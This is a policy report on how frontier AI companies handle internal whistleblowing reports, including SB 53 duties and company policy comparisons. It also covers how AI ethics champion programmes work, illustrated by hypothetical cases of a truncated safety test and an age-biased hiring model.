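Confidentiality agreements mainly restrict what employees tell outsiders, so the internal channel may be the only place where the evaluator can hand over the whole log without worrying about a contract. The company must then receive the report, acknowledge it, classify it, choose an investigator, assess the evidence, decide what to do, reply to the evaluator and, if the matter is serious, inform the board. A report can fail at any of these steps. Most of the examples come from OpenAI because it has published the most detailed description of its channel.

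### From intake to the board

At intake, the main risk is that the company works out who sent an anonymous report. Anthropic takes anonymous reports through NAVEX, an outside hotline provider, according to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). OpenAI (2026) says it cannot access the technical data that would identify an anonymous user of its Integrity Line, but can still exchange messages with that person. A company could still identify the reporter if few people had access to the test log behind the report, so a careful intake officer would ask for the records of every test on the model rather than just that one. OpenAI's October 2024 policy forbade staff to try to identify anonymous reporters. The main text of the 2026 version omits that rule, though it may survive in an employee handbook.

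OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within two business days. Speed matters partly because the reporter needs to know the message arrived, and partly because the company should preserve the evidence at the same time. If it deletes old logs automatically, a few weeks' delay could leave too little evidence to pursue the case.

Triage, the step at which the company classifies the report, probably matters most for AI concerns. OpenAI separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns". If an allegation of misconduct is credible, an investigator collects documents and interviews people, and the reporter normally hears back within 30 days. For a safety concern, OpenAI's compliance team consults subject experts and checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and promises only to tell the reporter when the review has ended.

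The softer process has a sensible basis. Many safety concerns are disagreements between competent colleagues, and people might stop making difficult judgements if each one could lead to an investigation. But if a senior executive had all the facts and still stopped the evaluator's test, the reviewers could conclude that the right person had made an informed decision and close the case without asking whether the test should have continued.

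The evaluator's report could be treated as a safety concern or as misconduct. OpenAI lists non-compliance with its safety framework as an example of a safety concern, but it counts breaking a law on AI safety as misconduct. A formal investigation should therefore be more likely if the evaluator leads with the false public statement, which would violate SB 53.

An investigator should not answer to anyone involved in the decision. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case. But the investigator ultimately reports to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome", and the policy doesn't cover the case where that manager approved the release. At Anthropic in December 2025, reports of breaches of its safety framework went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and reports about that officer went to the company's president. The officer would understand the truncated test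 immediately, but would also be judging a programme they help run.

Company lawyers have a different conflict, because their duty is to the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites advice from the National Whistleblower Center, an American support group, that insiders should generally avoid internal channels, especially those the legal department handles. It adds that OpenAI does not rule out claiming legal privilege over an investigation. If the evaluator later sued for retaliation, the company might be able to withhold the investigator's findings.

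Somebody also has to understand the evidence. A human resources investigator may be good at interviews but unable to tell whether a log stops partway because the machine crashed, the run was a duplicate or someone chose to stop it. The people who can tell often worked on the same release. An outside expert would be more independent, but would need access to the model and several days to learn how the company tests it.

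Even a good investigator can usually only recommend a response. Meanwhile the model stays in use, so the channel needs a quick process for requesting temporary limits on it. OpenAI's policy has no such process.

The company should then tell the evaluator what it found. It may have to keep disciplinary details private, but it can say whether it reran the test. An evaluator who hears nothing cannot tell whether the company investigated the concern carefully or forgot about it, and has more reason to report it outside the company. AIWI found no way for OpenAI staff to appeal the outcome.

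Serious cases should reach directors while the directors can still affect the result. At OpenAI, the compliance team decides whether to send a safety concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy gives employees who think the team is wrong no direct route to the board. Few developers have an independent officer who could step in. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that, of 12 companies, only Anthropic described something like an executive risk officer in detail, and seven made no commitment to involve internal auditors.

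### What SB 53 requires of the channel

Since January 2026, SB 53 has made some of these steps compulsory in California. Under section 1107.1(e), as FindLaw publishes it, a large frontier developer must:

- provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act;
- update the person every month on the status of the investigation and on what the company has done in response;
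- share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses.

Frontier developers of any size must also notify covered employees of their rights, either through a permanent workplace notice or in writing once a year.

The act sets no deadline for finishing an investigation. It does not require the investigator to be independent or technically competent, although a court might read some of this into the word "reasonable". The quarterly rule is slow for AI, because directors might not see a concern for almost three months, by which time millions of people might be using the model. The exclusion covers only the accused officer, so a close ally could still read the report.

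The act also invites some reports it may not protect. Covered employees can use the channel if they believe "in good faith" that there is a danger or a violation, but the ban on retaliation applies only if they have "reasonable cause to believe" it. Good faith normally requires only an honest belief, while reasonable cause also requires good grounds for it.

Suppose the evaluator had not seen the log and reported only a rumour, heard over lunch and believed, that somebody had stopped a test. The evaluator could still use the channel, but if the company then fired them, it could argue that a rumour was not reasonable cause. The log would probably meet both the standard for using the channel and the stricter one for protection. Legislators may have wanted to make the channel easy to use, but the gap between the standards leaves the least protection for early, half-formed concerns, which an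 internal channel should be well placed to sort out.

Like some ethics champions, a compliance officer or an outside hotline provider may not be a permitted recipient under section 1107.1. California's general whistleblower law covers only reports of violations. A judge would probably be reluctant to rule that an employee lost protection by using the channel the act requires, but nobody has tested this in court. The evaluator could avoid the argument by also telling a manager, but would then lose anonymity.

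The Dodd-Frank Act, a federal securities law, is stricter still. AIWI notes that it doesn't protect people from retaliation if they reported only internally and never went to the SEC.

OpenAI's policy partly avoids the mismatch by defining good faith as a reasonable belief that misconduct "may have occurred" or that a safety concern needs more attention. This standard is easier to meet than one that requires a belief that a violation did occur. But an at-will employee may be unable to enforce the policy's promise in court.

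AIWI also compared OpenAI's policy with SB 53 in January 2026. It found that the policy included the core requirements but no explicit commitment to monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors, annual notices or a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. OpenAI may do all of these things without having written them down. The policy goes beyond the act in one respect by opening the anonymous channel to everyone who works for the company, including contractors.

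### What the companies promise

The broadest comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety. It scores their whistleblowing policies from 0 to 10 on 29 criteria, using published documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Outsiders can check the documents but mostly have to trust the survey answers, so the table separates the two. The scores come from the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) and its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to June 2026.

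| Company | Published text | Company's survey answers | Score, late 2025 to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy, updated January 2026 | Acknowledges reports within 7 days and gives updates within 30 | 4.8 to 5.4 |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework only | A separate internal policy covers other violations | 4.7 to 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | Outcome within 90 days; staff may go to regulators if it misses its deadlines | 4.9 to 5.6 |
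| Meta | Code of conduct and harassment policy | General policy exists; procedure for catastrophic risks still in development | 2.2 to 4.7 |
| xAI | No policy | Covers violations of law; no deadlines (2025 answers) | 1.0 to 1.0 |

Microsoft isn't in the index, but the institute names it among the large companies that publish yearly whistleblowing statistics. None of the five companies in the table publishes them. Microsoft's safety framework directs employees to its ordinary channels, as the first section described.

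Small differences between these scores mean little. For example, the institute gave OpenAI 0 for anonymous two-way communication, though OpenAI's policy offers it. Full marks on that point would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, level with Google DeepMind's. Meta did not answer the survey in 2025 but did for the edition in which its score more than doubled, so some of the rise probably reflects better information rather than a better channel.

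Google DeepMind's score depends heavily on its own answers. In the 2025 survey, it told the Future of Life Institute that it had a public policy and pointed to Google's code of conduct, but the institute's assessors concluded that it had none. The company also reported the strictest deadlines of any developer, yet it scored 0 in the index for acknowledging reports within seven days, with no explanation.

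The companies' answers about their investigators' independence are suspiciously uniform. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI in 2025, and Meta in 2026, all chose the strongest option, which is that investigators can examine senior management and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI's published text is less reassuring because it refers to "alignment" between investigator and manager. OpenAI also said in 2026 that people can report to a board member or committee, but its policy doesn't list either as a contact.

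The answers on external reports are even harder to rely on. In the survey, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said they give broad protection to people who go to regulators, journalists or campaign groups after internal channels fail. But OpenAI added a note that mentioned only government bodies, and its policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct. An OpenAI employee who relied on the survey answer and went to a journalist could lose their job.

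The companies differ more on scope. Anthropic and Google DeepMind said in 2025 that they cover misleading statements to outsiders and gaps between public claims and internal practice, which describes the evaluator's case almost exactly. OpenAI did not select that option in 2025 or 2026. It did select violations of law and of its own safety framework, so the evaluator could probably still use its channel. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also said they protect former employees. OpenAI did not say this, and its policy mentions former employees only in the appendix for the EU.

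xAI promised the least. In 2025 it told the institute that its policy forbade none of the specific forms of retaliation in the survey, such as dismissal or harassment. Asked why it kept the policy private, it answered that the policy "only applies to xAI employees", according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). It did not answer the 2026 survey.

Some channels have improved. In 2025 OpenAI reported that it had no deadlines for acknowledging reports or giving updates, but its 2026 policy sets deadlines for both. Anthropic's early 2026 update to its published policy added more ways to report and a route for employees who only want to ask whether something might be a breach. That route could be particularly useful to an evaluator who has seen one odd log and doesn't want to accuse anybody.

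Meta told the institute that reports under its planned procedure would reach an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Those people can act on a report, but they may also have approved the release being criticised. If Meta is a large frontier developer, SB 53 has required it to offer a channel for such reports since January 2026. Meta's general policy might meet this requirement, but outsiders cannot check because Meta has not published it.

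### The campaign for publication

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) has campaigned since July 2025 for AI companies to publish their policies. AIWI announced the campaign at a National Whistleblower Day event on Capitol Hill (*AI Companies*), and more than 35 people and organisations later signed the call.

AIWI's ratings page, *AI Companies*, has three levels. Level 0 requires a company to disclose little more than the existence of a policy, Level 1 requires the full policy, and Level 2 requires figures on how the channel performs. In June 2026 all six companies rated (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Mistral) met Level 0, only OpenAI met Level 1, and none met Level 2. Anthropic fell short of Level 1 because it had published only part of its policy. The levels measure openness, so a company could reach Level 1 by publishing a bad policy.

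AIWI's main argument is that employees usually try the internal channel first. *Call on AI Companies* reports that three-quarters of SEC whistleblower award recipients had first tried to raise the problem internally. AIWI also says that 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC documented involved people who had reported internally first. The 95% figure doesn't show how likely retaliation is after an internal report, because if most people report internally first, most victims of retaliation will have done so too.

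Companies have responded differently. OpenAI discussed AIWI's criticisms of its 2024 policy, and its 2026 version wholly or partly met 8 of the group's 13 recommendations. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before it received them, so the campaign may explain only some of the changes. Anthropic published its partial policy in December 2025, without a scandal forcing it to. Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, did not reply when Transformer asked whether they would publish theirs. One company, which AIWI declined to name, sent the group a cease-and-desist letter.

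Companies have little obvious reason to keep their reporting procedures secret, because describing who receives reports and how quickly they reply reveals nothing about a model. Publishing the procedures might attract criticism, as it did for OpenAI, but it also lets job applicants compare employers and lets lawyers find gaps before they leave an employee unprotected.

### Figures that would show whether a channel works

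A published policy shows what a company has promised, but not whether the compliance team has time to investigate, whether managers quietly punish people, or whether staff know that the channel exists. Many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know of their company's system or didn't understand it.

Outcome figures would say much more, although each needs some interpretation:

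- **Reports received and resolved.** A low number could mean few problems or frightened staff. It is more useful alongside an anonymous survey of whether employees know and trust the channel.
- **What changed.** The company could publish how often a safety report led it to rerun a test, limit a model or correct a statement.
- **Time taken.** For AI, the delay before a report reaches someone who can limit the model is more important than the date on which the company closes the file.
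- **What happened to the people who reported.** If 30% leave within a year, compared with 10% of similar colleagues, something is probably wrong even if nobody has complained of retaliation.
- **The anonymous share.** If more people give their names over time, they may be becoming less afraid.

Companies in other industries already publish some of this. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. If a frontier developer receives only a few serious safety reports a year, a detailed breakdown could identify the people who made them. The developer could instead publish combined figures for several years or give the full figures to an outside auditor.

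No developer in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index scored any points for measuring effectiveness. Anthropic has come closest to committing to this. Its published policy provides for monitoring and for internal and external reviews, but the company has not said what it will measure or whether it will publish the results.

### The evaluator's report in two channels

In this hypothetical timeline, the evaluator sends the same anonymous report, with the log attached, to two large frontier developers on 1 March 2027. Each has already released the model.

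| Date | Sound channel | Weak channel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Compliance acknowledges the report and preserves the logs of every test on the model | The report sits in the legal department's inbox |
| 4 March | Compliance classifies it as a possible violation of SB 53, appoints an investigator who answers to the board's audit committee, and alerts the committee's chair | No action |
| 11 March | An outside expert confirms that nobody finished the test elsewhere | A lawyer classifies it as a disagreement about testing and forwards it to the head of testing, who had stopped the test |
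| 12 March | The company limits the model's cyber capabilities and restarts the test | The head of testing checks who opened the log and identifies the evaluator |
| 26 March | The test ends and shows no dangerous capability | No action |
| 30 March | The company lifts the limits, corrects its public statement and tells the evaluator | First monthly update: the matter is under review |
| 29 April | Compliance asks through the hotline whether anyone has retaliated | Second update: the right people made the decision, and the case is closed |
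| 19 May | Directors discuss the full report and why the published statement was wrong | Directors receive the report and the response at the back of a long board pack |
| 14 June | Compliance asks again about retaliation | The evaluator's manager moves the evaluator off dangerous-capability tests |

The model turned out to be safe, but the first company still needed the report, because it had told the public something false and had released the model without knowing whether it was dangerous. The sound channel took four weeks to settle the matter, which is fast for an internal investigation but would have been too slow if attackers had been using the model since its release.

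The second company has arguably met all three of SB 53's specific duties for the channel, because it accepted an anonymous report, sent monthly updates and showed the directors the file within a quarter. But a court might still decide that sending a complaint to the person it accuses is not a "reasonable" process. The evaluator could also go to the attorney general, but the head of testing has known since 12 March who sent the report.

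## What an AI ethics champion does

An AI ethics champion explains the organisation's rules on AI to a team, helps the team apply them, and passes on difficult cases. The champion should be involved while the team is deciding what to build and how to test it, whereas people usually use an internal reporting channel after somebody has noticed a problem.

### Where the role comes from

Companies borrowed the idea from software security. A large software company has far more product teams than security specialists, so it trains a "security champion" in each team to answer routine questions and call in a specialist for the hard ones. Compliance departments similarly use "ambassadors" to explain the rules on matters such as gifts and bribery to their colleagues.

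Microsoft already had champions for security, open source and several other subjects when it added champions for responsible AI, according to *How global tech companies can champion ethical AI*, by O'Brien, Sweetman and two colleagues. All four worked at Microsoft and hoped to repeat the change in security after 2002, when a memo from Bill Gates led the company to build security checks into its whole development process.

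An ethics champion may find it harder than a security champion to get a problem fixed. A security champion can often demonstrate a flaw by exploiting it, and few teams want to ship a product that attackers can break into. An ethics champion may first have to persuade the team that a flaw exists, and fixing it might mean giving up a feature the team likes.

### Four programmes

*A new organizational role for Artificial Intelligence* (Benjamins, 2020) notes that Microsoft and the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica independently chose the name "Responsible AI Champion". IBM calls its version "focal points". The US Defense Department piloted the role in 2020 at its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). The table summarises what the four organisations have published about the role.

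| | Telefónica | Microsoft | IBM | US Defense Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Mostly AI enthusiasts who had already read about ethics; also staff from regulation or data protection | People with an interest or standing in the subject, often early adopters | Representatives of each business unit, with official roles | 15 JAIC staff from different functions |
| Training | A dedicated programme | Courses tailored to each role | Training in AI ethics | Nine weeks, with weekly sessions |
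| Time | Part-time; hours not stated | On top of a full-time job; hours not stated | Not stated | Back to normal jobs after training |
| Where concerns go | A group of senior experts | Lead champions and division leaders; the Office of Responsible AI for sensitive uses | The AI Ethics Board | Not stated |
| Powers | Advise and escalate | Advise, review assessments and escalate | Assess, clear low-risk cases and escalate | Advise and escalate |
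| In 2026 | Probably running | Running | Unclear | Apparently ended |

IBM's programme is the most formal. Santa Clara University's *3 lessons from IBM on designing responsible ethical AI* distinguishes the focal points from IBM's "advocacy network", whose volunteers promote ethical technology among their colleagues. IBM therefore partly separates promotion from assessment, while Microsoft and Telefónica give both jobs to the same people.

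The Defense Department's 15 champions came from areas including human resources, acquisition and budgeting, according to Weingarten. JAIC's *The DoD AI Ethical Principles* says they were to return to their teams as the organisation's "eyes and ears on the ground" and escalate any concerns. JAIC (2020) declared the pilot a success and cited very positive feedback from participants. The feedback suggests they liked the course, but it doesn't show that any of them later changed an AI system.

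Of the four programmes, only Microsoft's is clearly still running. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes champions embedded across its product groups, under division leaders and a council of senior executives that meets quarterly. Telefónica lists champions among the key roles in *We have updated our artificial intelligence principles*, which is undated but mentions the EU AI Act coming into force, so it probably dates from 2024 or later. IBM (2024) called its focal points essential in November 2024. It has since renamed its AI Ethics Board the Responsible Technology Board, and its current governance description covers the board but doesn't mention focal points, though they may still exist under the renamed board.

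The Defense Department planned a second, department-wide pilot for spring 2021, according to JAIC's *The AI Ethics Journey Will Hit New Heights in 2021*. There is no public sign of the programme after that. The department later folded JAIC into a new office, as Defense Daily's *Pentagon’s New Lead Data And AI Office Reaches Full Operational Capability* reports. Oliverio's (2026) *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* reports that by February 2026 the office overseeing responsible AI had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts. That month the department counted 378 uses of AI, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by GAO, Congress's spending watchdog. Trained champions in other teams would be especially useful to an office that small, though it might not have enough staff to handle what they sent in.

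### A hiring model, step by step

Suppose the ordinary firm has built its screening model but not yet switched it on. The team that built it has a champion, a data engineer who volunteered. The firm suggests spending two hours a week on the role but has not reduced the engineer's other work. The manager in charge of the model is also the champion's line manager.

On 11 January 2027 the champion hears in a planning meeting that the model will go live on 15 February. The champion first has to recognise this as a sensitive use. Microsoft applies that label if foreseeable use or misuse could have a consequential effect on a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The model qualifies because deciding who gets a job interview affects life opportunities. The champion adds it to the firm's register of AI systems, which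 takes an hour.

Two days later the champion spends two hours questioning the team. Telefónica's *Responsible artificial intelligence* suggests starting with questions such as whether there is a risk of discrimination, whether the data is representative and whether anyone can explain the model's results. The most useful question here is whether anyone has compared results by age, and nobody has. The team has checked only that the model agrees with recruiters' past decisions, so if those recruiters preferred younger people, the model may have learned to do the same.

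The next step is an impact assessment, a written account of whom the system could harm and how the team will prevent it. Microsoft's internal IT organisation does this in two stages, according to the company's *Responsible AI*. During design, the engineers register the system and name the champion who should review it. Before release, they document the data, the possible harms and the safeguards, and specialists in areas such as privacy and security review the sensitive cases. IBM's assessors also look at how the board decided earlier cases, according to Reed's *What should an AI ethics governance framework look like?* This should save time and make it harder to treat two similar products differently.

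The invented firm uses a shorter form. The champion spends five hours on it between 18 and 22 January, mostly chasing answers, while the analyst runs the model on last year's applications. Among applicants with similar records, the model accepts 480 of 1,600 people under 50 (30%) and 60 of 400 people aged 50 or over (15%). At the younger group's rate, it would have accepted 120 older applicants, 60 more than it did. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

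On 26 January the champion spends two hours writing advice for the manager. The champion recommends postponing the launch by four weeks, finding out which inputs reveal an applicant's age (graduation year is a likely one), retraining the model without them and repeating the comparison. Recruiters can keep reading applications themselves in the meantime. This gives the manager an alternative to cancelling the project, which probably makes the advice easier to accept.

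The manager doesn't reply, so on 28 January the champion spends an hour referring the case to the firm's two-person ethics team. A champion at Telefónica would do this if they and the local volunteer experts couldn't resolve the question. A focal point at IBM would send any higher-risk case to the board with a formal risk assessment. The ethics team talks to the champion for an hour on 3 February, agrees with the advice and tells the manager so.

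The champion's remaining task is to follow up by checking that the team has acted on the advice and, after launch, that the fix still works on new applicants. On 5 February the champion meets the manager for an hour to ask which changes the team will make. The manager declines to make any before launch, saying that the model selects the people recruiters have always selected, that the recruitment department needs it for the spring intake, and that the team can look into age afterwards.

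### Advising, escalating and blocking

The champion has advised the manager and escalated the case to the ethics team, but neither step obliges the manager to act. To block the launch, someone would need the authority to keep the model switched off until the team had dealt with the problem.

Champions can usually advise and escalate, but none of the four organisations describes an explicit power to block. Microsoft comes closest, because its projects must pass reviews before going live and champions carry out some of those reviews. But it does not explain what happens if the champion and the team disagree.

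IBM's focal points, by contrast, can clear low-risk cases themselves. This speeds up harmless projects and leaves the board more time for the rest. But if a focal point wrongly classifies a hiring model as low-risk, the board may never see it. An organisation could check for such errors by having the board review a random sample of cleared cases.

Some review boards can block AI projects. Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight had a review board at their organisation, and five of those boards could decide whether a project went ahead. All five were in health or finance. The boards at the one technology company and the one government body could only advise. The sample is too small to show how common each arrangement is,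 but the pattern makes sense, since banks and hospitals required internal approval long before they adopted AI.

Letting champions pause a sensitive launch for a short period, say ten working days, seems more promising than giving each of them a permanent veto. The pause would lapse unless the ethics team or a board confirmed it. A permanent veto would probably be a mistake because champions are part-time and vary in expertise, and a team that feared a veto might tell its champion less. In the hiring case, a pause starting on 5 February would have delayed the model's launch and required someone other than the manager to make a decision.

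### Faults in the design

The champion spent 13 hours on the hiring model in four weeks, five more than the suggested eight. The extra hours came out of ordinary work or evenings, and a second project in the same month would have made the overrun much worse. None of the four organisations gives a figure for champions' hours in its public descriptions. Benjamins reasonably calls the position "more a role than a fulltime job" in organisations that are just starting, but a part-time role still needs time set aside for it. One of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees had trouble getting timely reviews from volunteers because their main jobs came first.

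The manager who rejected the advice will also write the champion's appraisal, which can matter even without an open threat. The manager might accurately record that the champion fell behind on engineering work in January but leave out the reason. The head of the ethics team could help by writing the part of the appraisal that covers the champion's duties and agreeing the hours for those duties with the manager in advance.

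When the champion escalated, the ethics team could only repeat the champion's advice to the manager who had ignored it. At Microsoft, a champion could try a lead champion or a division leader, and the company says it has updated its whistleblower policy to address AI concerns. A smaller firm may have nobody between the manager and the chief executive.

Benjamins suggests that the data protection officer would make a good champion, which could help with both problems. EU law requires these officers to report directly to the highest level of management, and forbids the company to dismiss or penalise them for doing their job. That protection covers data protection work, though, so an officer who objected to a model on other ethical grounds might not be able to rely on it.

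Another problem is that some champions have to encourage the use of AI as well as question it. Telefónica says its champions are responsible for AI in each business unit, and also prepares them to be "promoters of responsible AI". A champion whose unit is under pressure to adopt more AI may find it awkward to tell a team not to launch. Choosing enthusiasts, as Microsoft and Telefónica have done, could make this worse. But enthusiasts are likely to understand the systems, and engineers may take them more seriously than a sceptic from another department. An organisation could keep the enthusiasts as champions and give targets for AI adoption to somebody else.

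Making champions more independent can also distance them from technical work. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) argues for working closely with technical teams and warns against keeping people with ethics expertise separate from them. The champion in the example learned about the model early because they were in the planning meeting. An outsider with more authority might have heard about it only after launch. It therefore seems better to leave the champion in the team and change who appraises them and who receives their referrals. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a research review, similarly recommends dedicated staff, clear routes for escalation and explicit authority over decisions.

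### Other internal roles

A champion is a cheap way to cover many teams, but organisations can use other roles alongside or instead of one.

| Role | Independence from the product's manager | Usual powers | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer champion | Low | Advise and escalate | The main job comes first |
| Appointed champion | Low, unless somebody else appraises the work | Advise, escalate and sometimes clear low-risk cases | May have little interest in the subject |
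| Full-time ethics officer | Higher, if the officer reports to senior leaders | Advise; sometimes approve or refuse | Too much depends on one person |
| Review board | High, if most members come from elsewhere | Approve or refuse in some organisations, advise in others | Can be slow |
| Ombudsperson | High | Hear concerns in confidence and mediate | Cannot usually order a change |

Appointing a champion makes it easier to put the duties in a job description and argue for the time to do them. Volunteers may care more, but they can also stop doing the work when they get busy.

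A full-time officer has the time that a champion lacks. Four of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees worked in organisations that gave one person, typically a chief AI officer or chief data officer, the power to approve algorithms. They valued the quick decisions and clear responsibility. Interviewees also mentioned drawbacks, including overwork, gaps in knowledge, conflicts of interest and disruption when the person left. A chief AI officer whose bonus depends on launching products would have much the same conflict as the manager in the example.

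An advisory board brings in more kinds of expertise but takes longer. One interviewee in finance said low-risk approvals could be almost instant and complex ones took between two weeks and a month. Another, in health, described a process that could last more than a year. If the champion had gone to a board on 5 February, the model might well have launched before the board replied.

In Wharton's *Dr. Richard Benjamins discusses Telefónica’s journey towards responsible AI*, Benjamins distinguishes between ethics committees based on permission and those based on problems. If every sensitive project needs permission, a busy or timid champion can do less damage, because the case should still reach the committee. A committee that hears only about problems depends on somebody recognising them and being willing to report them.

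An ombudsperson is a neutral official outside the management chain who hears concerns in confidence and tries to settle them informally. The analyst could discuss the age comparison with an ombudsperson without telling the manager, while a champion in the same team might be unable to offer that confidentiality. But an ombudsperson generally gets involved only when somebody asks, and may need help to understand the model.

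The best arrangement for the hiring model would probably have been a champion in the team and a rule that a board or officer outside the team must approve any sensitive use before it launches. The champion would still have needed most of the 13 hours to find the problem and explain it. But the model would have stayed switched off when the manager declined to act on 5 February.

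## What studies found about champions and ethics teams

Nobody seems to have published a study comparing AI teams that have an ethics champion with similar teams that don't. Most of the evidence comes from interviews and surveys, and most participants were full-time ethics staff or managers rather than champions. Their accounts explain fairly well how companies come to ignore ethics advice, but they can't show how much worse the products would have been without it.

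### Who took part

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* reviews 161 studies from 2019 to August 2025. Researchers used interviews in 106 of them and surveys in 28, but ran controlled experiments in only two.

Among the older studies, *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) examined "ethics owners", the people technology companies had made responsible for ethics. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with staff at 19 organisations about what helped or hindered their work on responsible AI. *Responsible AI Management* (Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz) reports a survey of American companies about their programmes and the value they got from them. More recently, *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a governance team's attempts to interest data scientists in responsible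 AI. The table adds two studies from earlier sections.

| Study | When | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | Published 2019 | 17 interviews, plus observation |
| Rakova and colleagues | Late 2019 | 26 interviews and a workshop |
| *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* | Published 2023 | 25 interviews, plus about 40 hours at public events |
| Hirsch and colleagues | February to July 2023 | 75 survey responses |
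| Hadley and colleagues | July to September 2023 | 17 interviews |
| Nahar and colleagues | April to November 2023, with a later experiment | About 22 hours of observation in one organisation; experiment with 29 people |

Even the 2025 paper relies on observations from 2023, so the evidence is older than the publication dates suggest. None of these studies focuses on the teams that test frontier models for catastrophic risks.

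The samples may also be unrepresentative. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on 25 interviews, obtained by contacting more than 150 people. Many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice. Some of the worst experiences may therefore be missing, although people with a grievance may also have been keener to talk. The problem is bigger for the survey, which one of its partners emailed to 35,000 people and which produced only 75 usable responses. Hirsch and colleagues acknowledge that companies with good programmes were probably more likely to answer, which would make the results too optimistic.

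### Persuasion without authority

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* found that product teams were mostly friendly to ethics workers but usually didn't have to follow their recommendations. The ethics workers had to win people over one at a time. One worker would find out who had the most influence on a team before presenting any results to it. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product.

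People in these roles tended to work closely with teams that were already interested, and sometimes gave up on the others. This is a sensible use of one person's limited time, but the products that most need scrutiny may get the least. A director at one large company told the researchers he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely surfaced. But academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

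Persuasion does sometimes work. Of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 did their responsible AI work on top of their official jobs, which makes them the closest to champions in any of these studies. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go live, and their results led the organisation to set up a full-time team. A few advocates made responsible AI a company-wide priority. One interviewee built support by sending colleagues screenshots of an algorithm's bad results. These are the best examples of champions changing an organisation, but the participants reported them themselves, and nobody counted the failed attempts.

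Nahar and colleagues found much less success, mostly through direct observation. They use "champion" for anyone committed to responsible AI, including the members of the governance team they observed. The team wrote templates and training materials, coached data scientists individually and checked on their progress, but the data scientists did as little as they could. In the project meetings the governance team attended, responsible AI came up once, in passing. One data scientist skipped the fairness section of a template, and another team filled in its forms afterwards to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked one data scientist whether a project raised any concerns, the data scientist immediately said no.

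The study covered a single organisation, and the researchers mainly observed meetings, so they may have missed useful conversations elsewhere. But the result is discouraging because the governance team did most of what a champion is supposed to do and had more time to do it.

The researchers then tested a different way of getting people's attention. They asked 29 practitioners, most of them not already committed to responsible AI, to identify harms that their own systems might cause, with the help of stories from a language model. Some stories were ordinary, and others were vivid, meant to be surprising, severe and specific. In one vivid story, a maintenance model keeps postponing repairs to a lift because its only user is a disabled employee, until the lift breaks down with him inside. People who read the vivid stories spent about ten times as long identifying harms as people who read the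 ordinary ones, and added five times as many new categories of harm.

The experiment measured engagement while people used the tool, not whether anyone later changed a system. Still, it suggests that a champion might do better with one concrete story about the team's own product than with another template. In the hiring case, the story could be about a well-qualified 58-year-old whom the model rejects because of a graduation date.

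### Deadlines, metrics and personal risk

Companies judge product teams mainly on launches and on numbers such as revenue or monthly users, which affects how much evidence an ethics worker needs. A doctoral student in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His team wanted to slow some activity on the platform to reduce harm, but had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing. He never saw anyone produce evidence that strong, and without it the company carried on as before.

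Some engineers were willing to help but wanted a numerical target. When one ethics worker recommended tools for measuring fairness, the engineers asked whether the threshold was 80% or 85%. Often there was no agreed answer, and choosing a threshold meant deciding what counted as fair for that product.

Ethics workers also struggled to show that their work was worth paying for. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed said they lacked measures of its effect, and volunteers had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews. At nearly every meeting of ethics owners that Metcalf and colleagues attended, someone raised the problem of including ethics work in annual appraisals. One ethics owner told them that ethics never makes a company money but can save it a lot. Such savings are hard to demonstrate because they come from avoiding scandals and lawsuits.

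Review boards have the same difficulty, even when they can stop a project. Hadley and colleagues found that some boards counted reviews or approvals, but none of the interviewees could give a clear threshold for success. One board counted the problems it caught before deployment, which seems more useful, though a low count could mean that the products had few problems or that the reviewers missed them.

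The survey's findings were more positive. Every respondent said their company got at least some value from its responsible AI programme, and almost 40% said it got "a lot" or "a great deal". They attributed more of this value to better products, greater trust and lower risk than to living up to the company's values, so there may be some truth in the offer to help make a better product. But many respondents were probably rating programmes they helped to run. Companies with more developed programmes also reported more value, though this could be because well-run companies are better both at developing programmes and at getting value from them.

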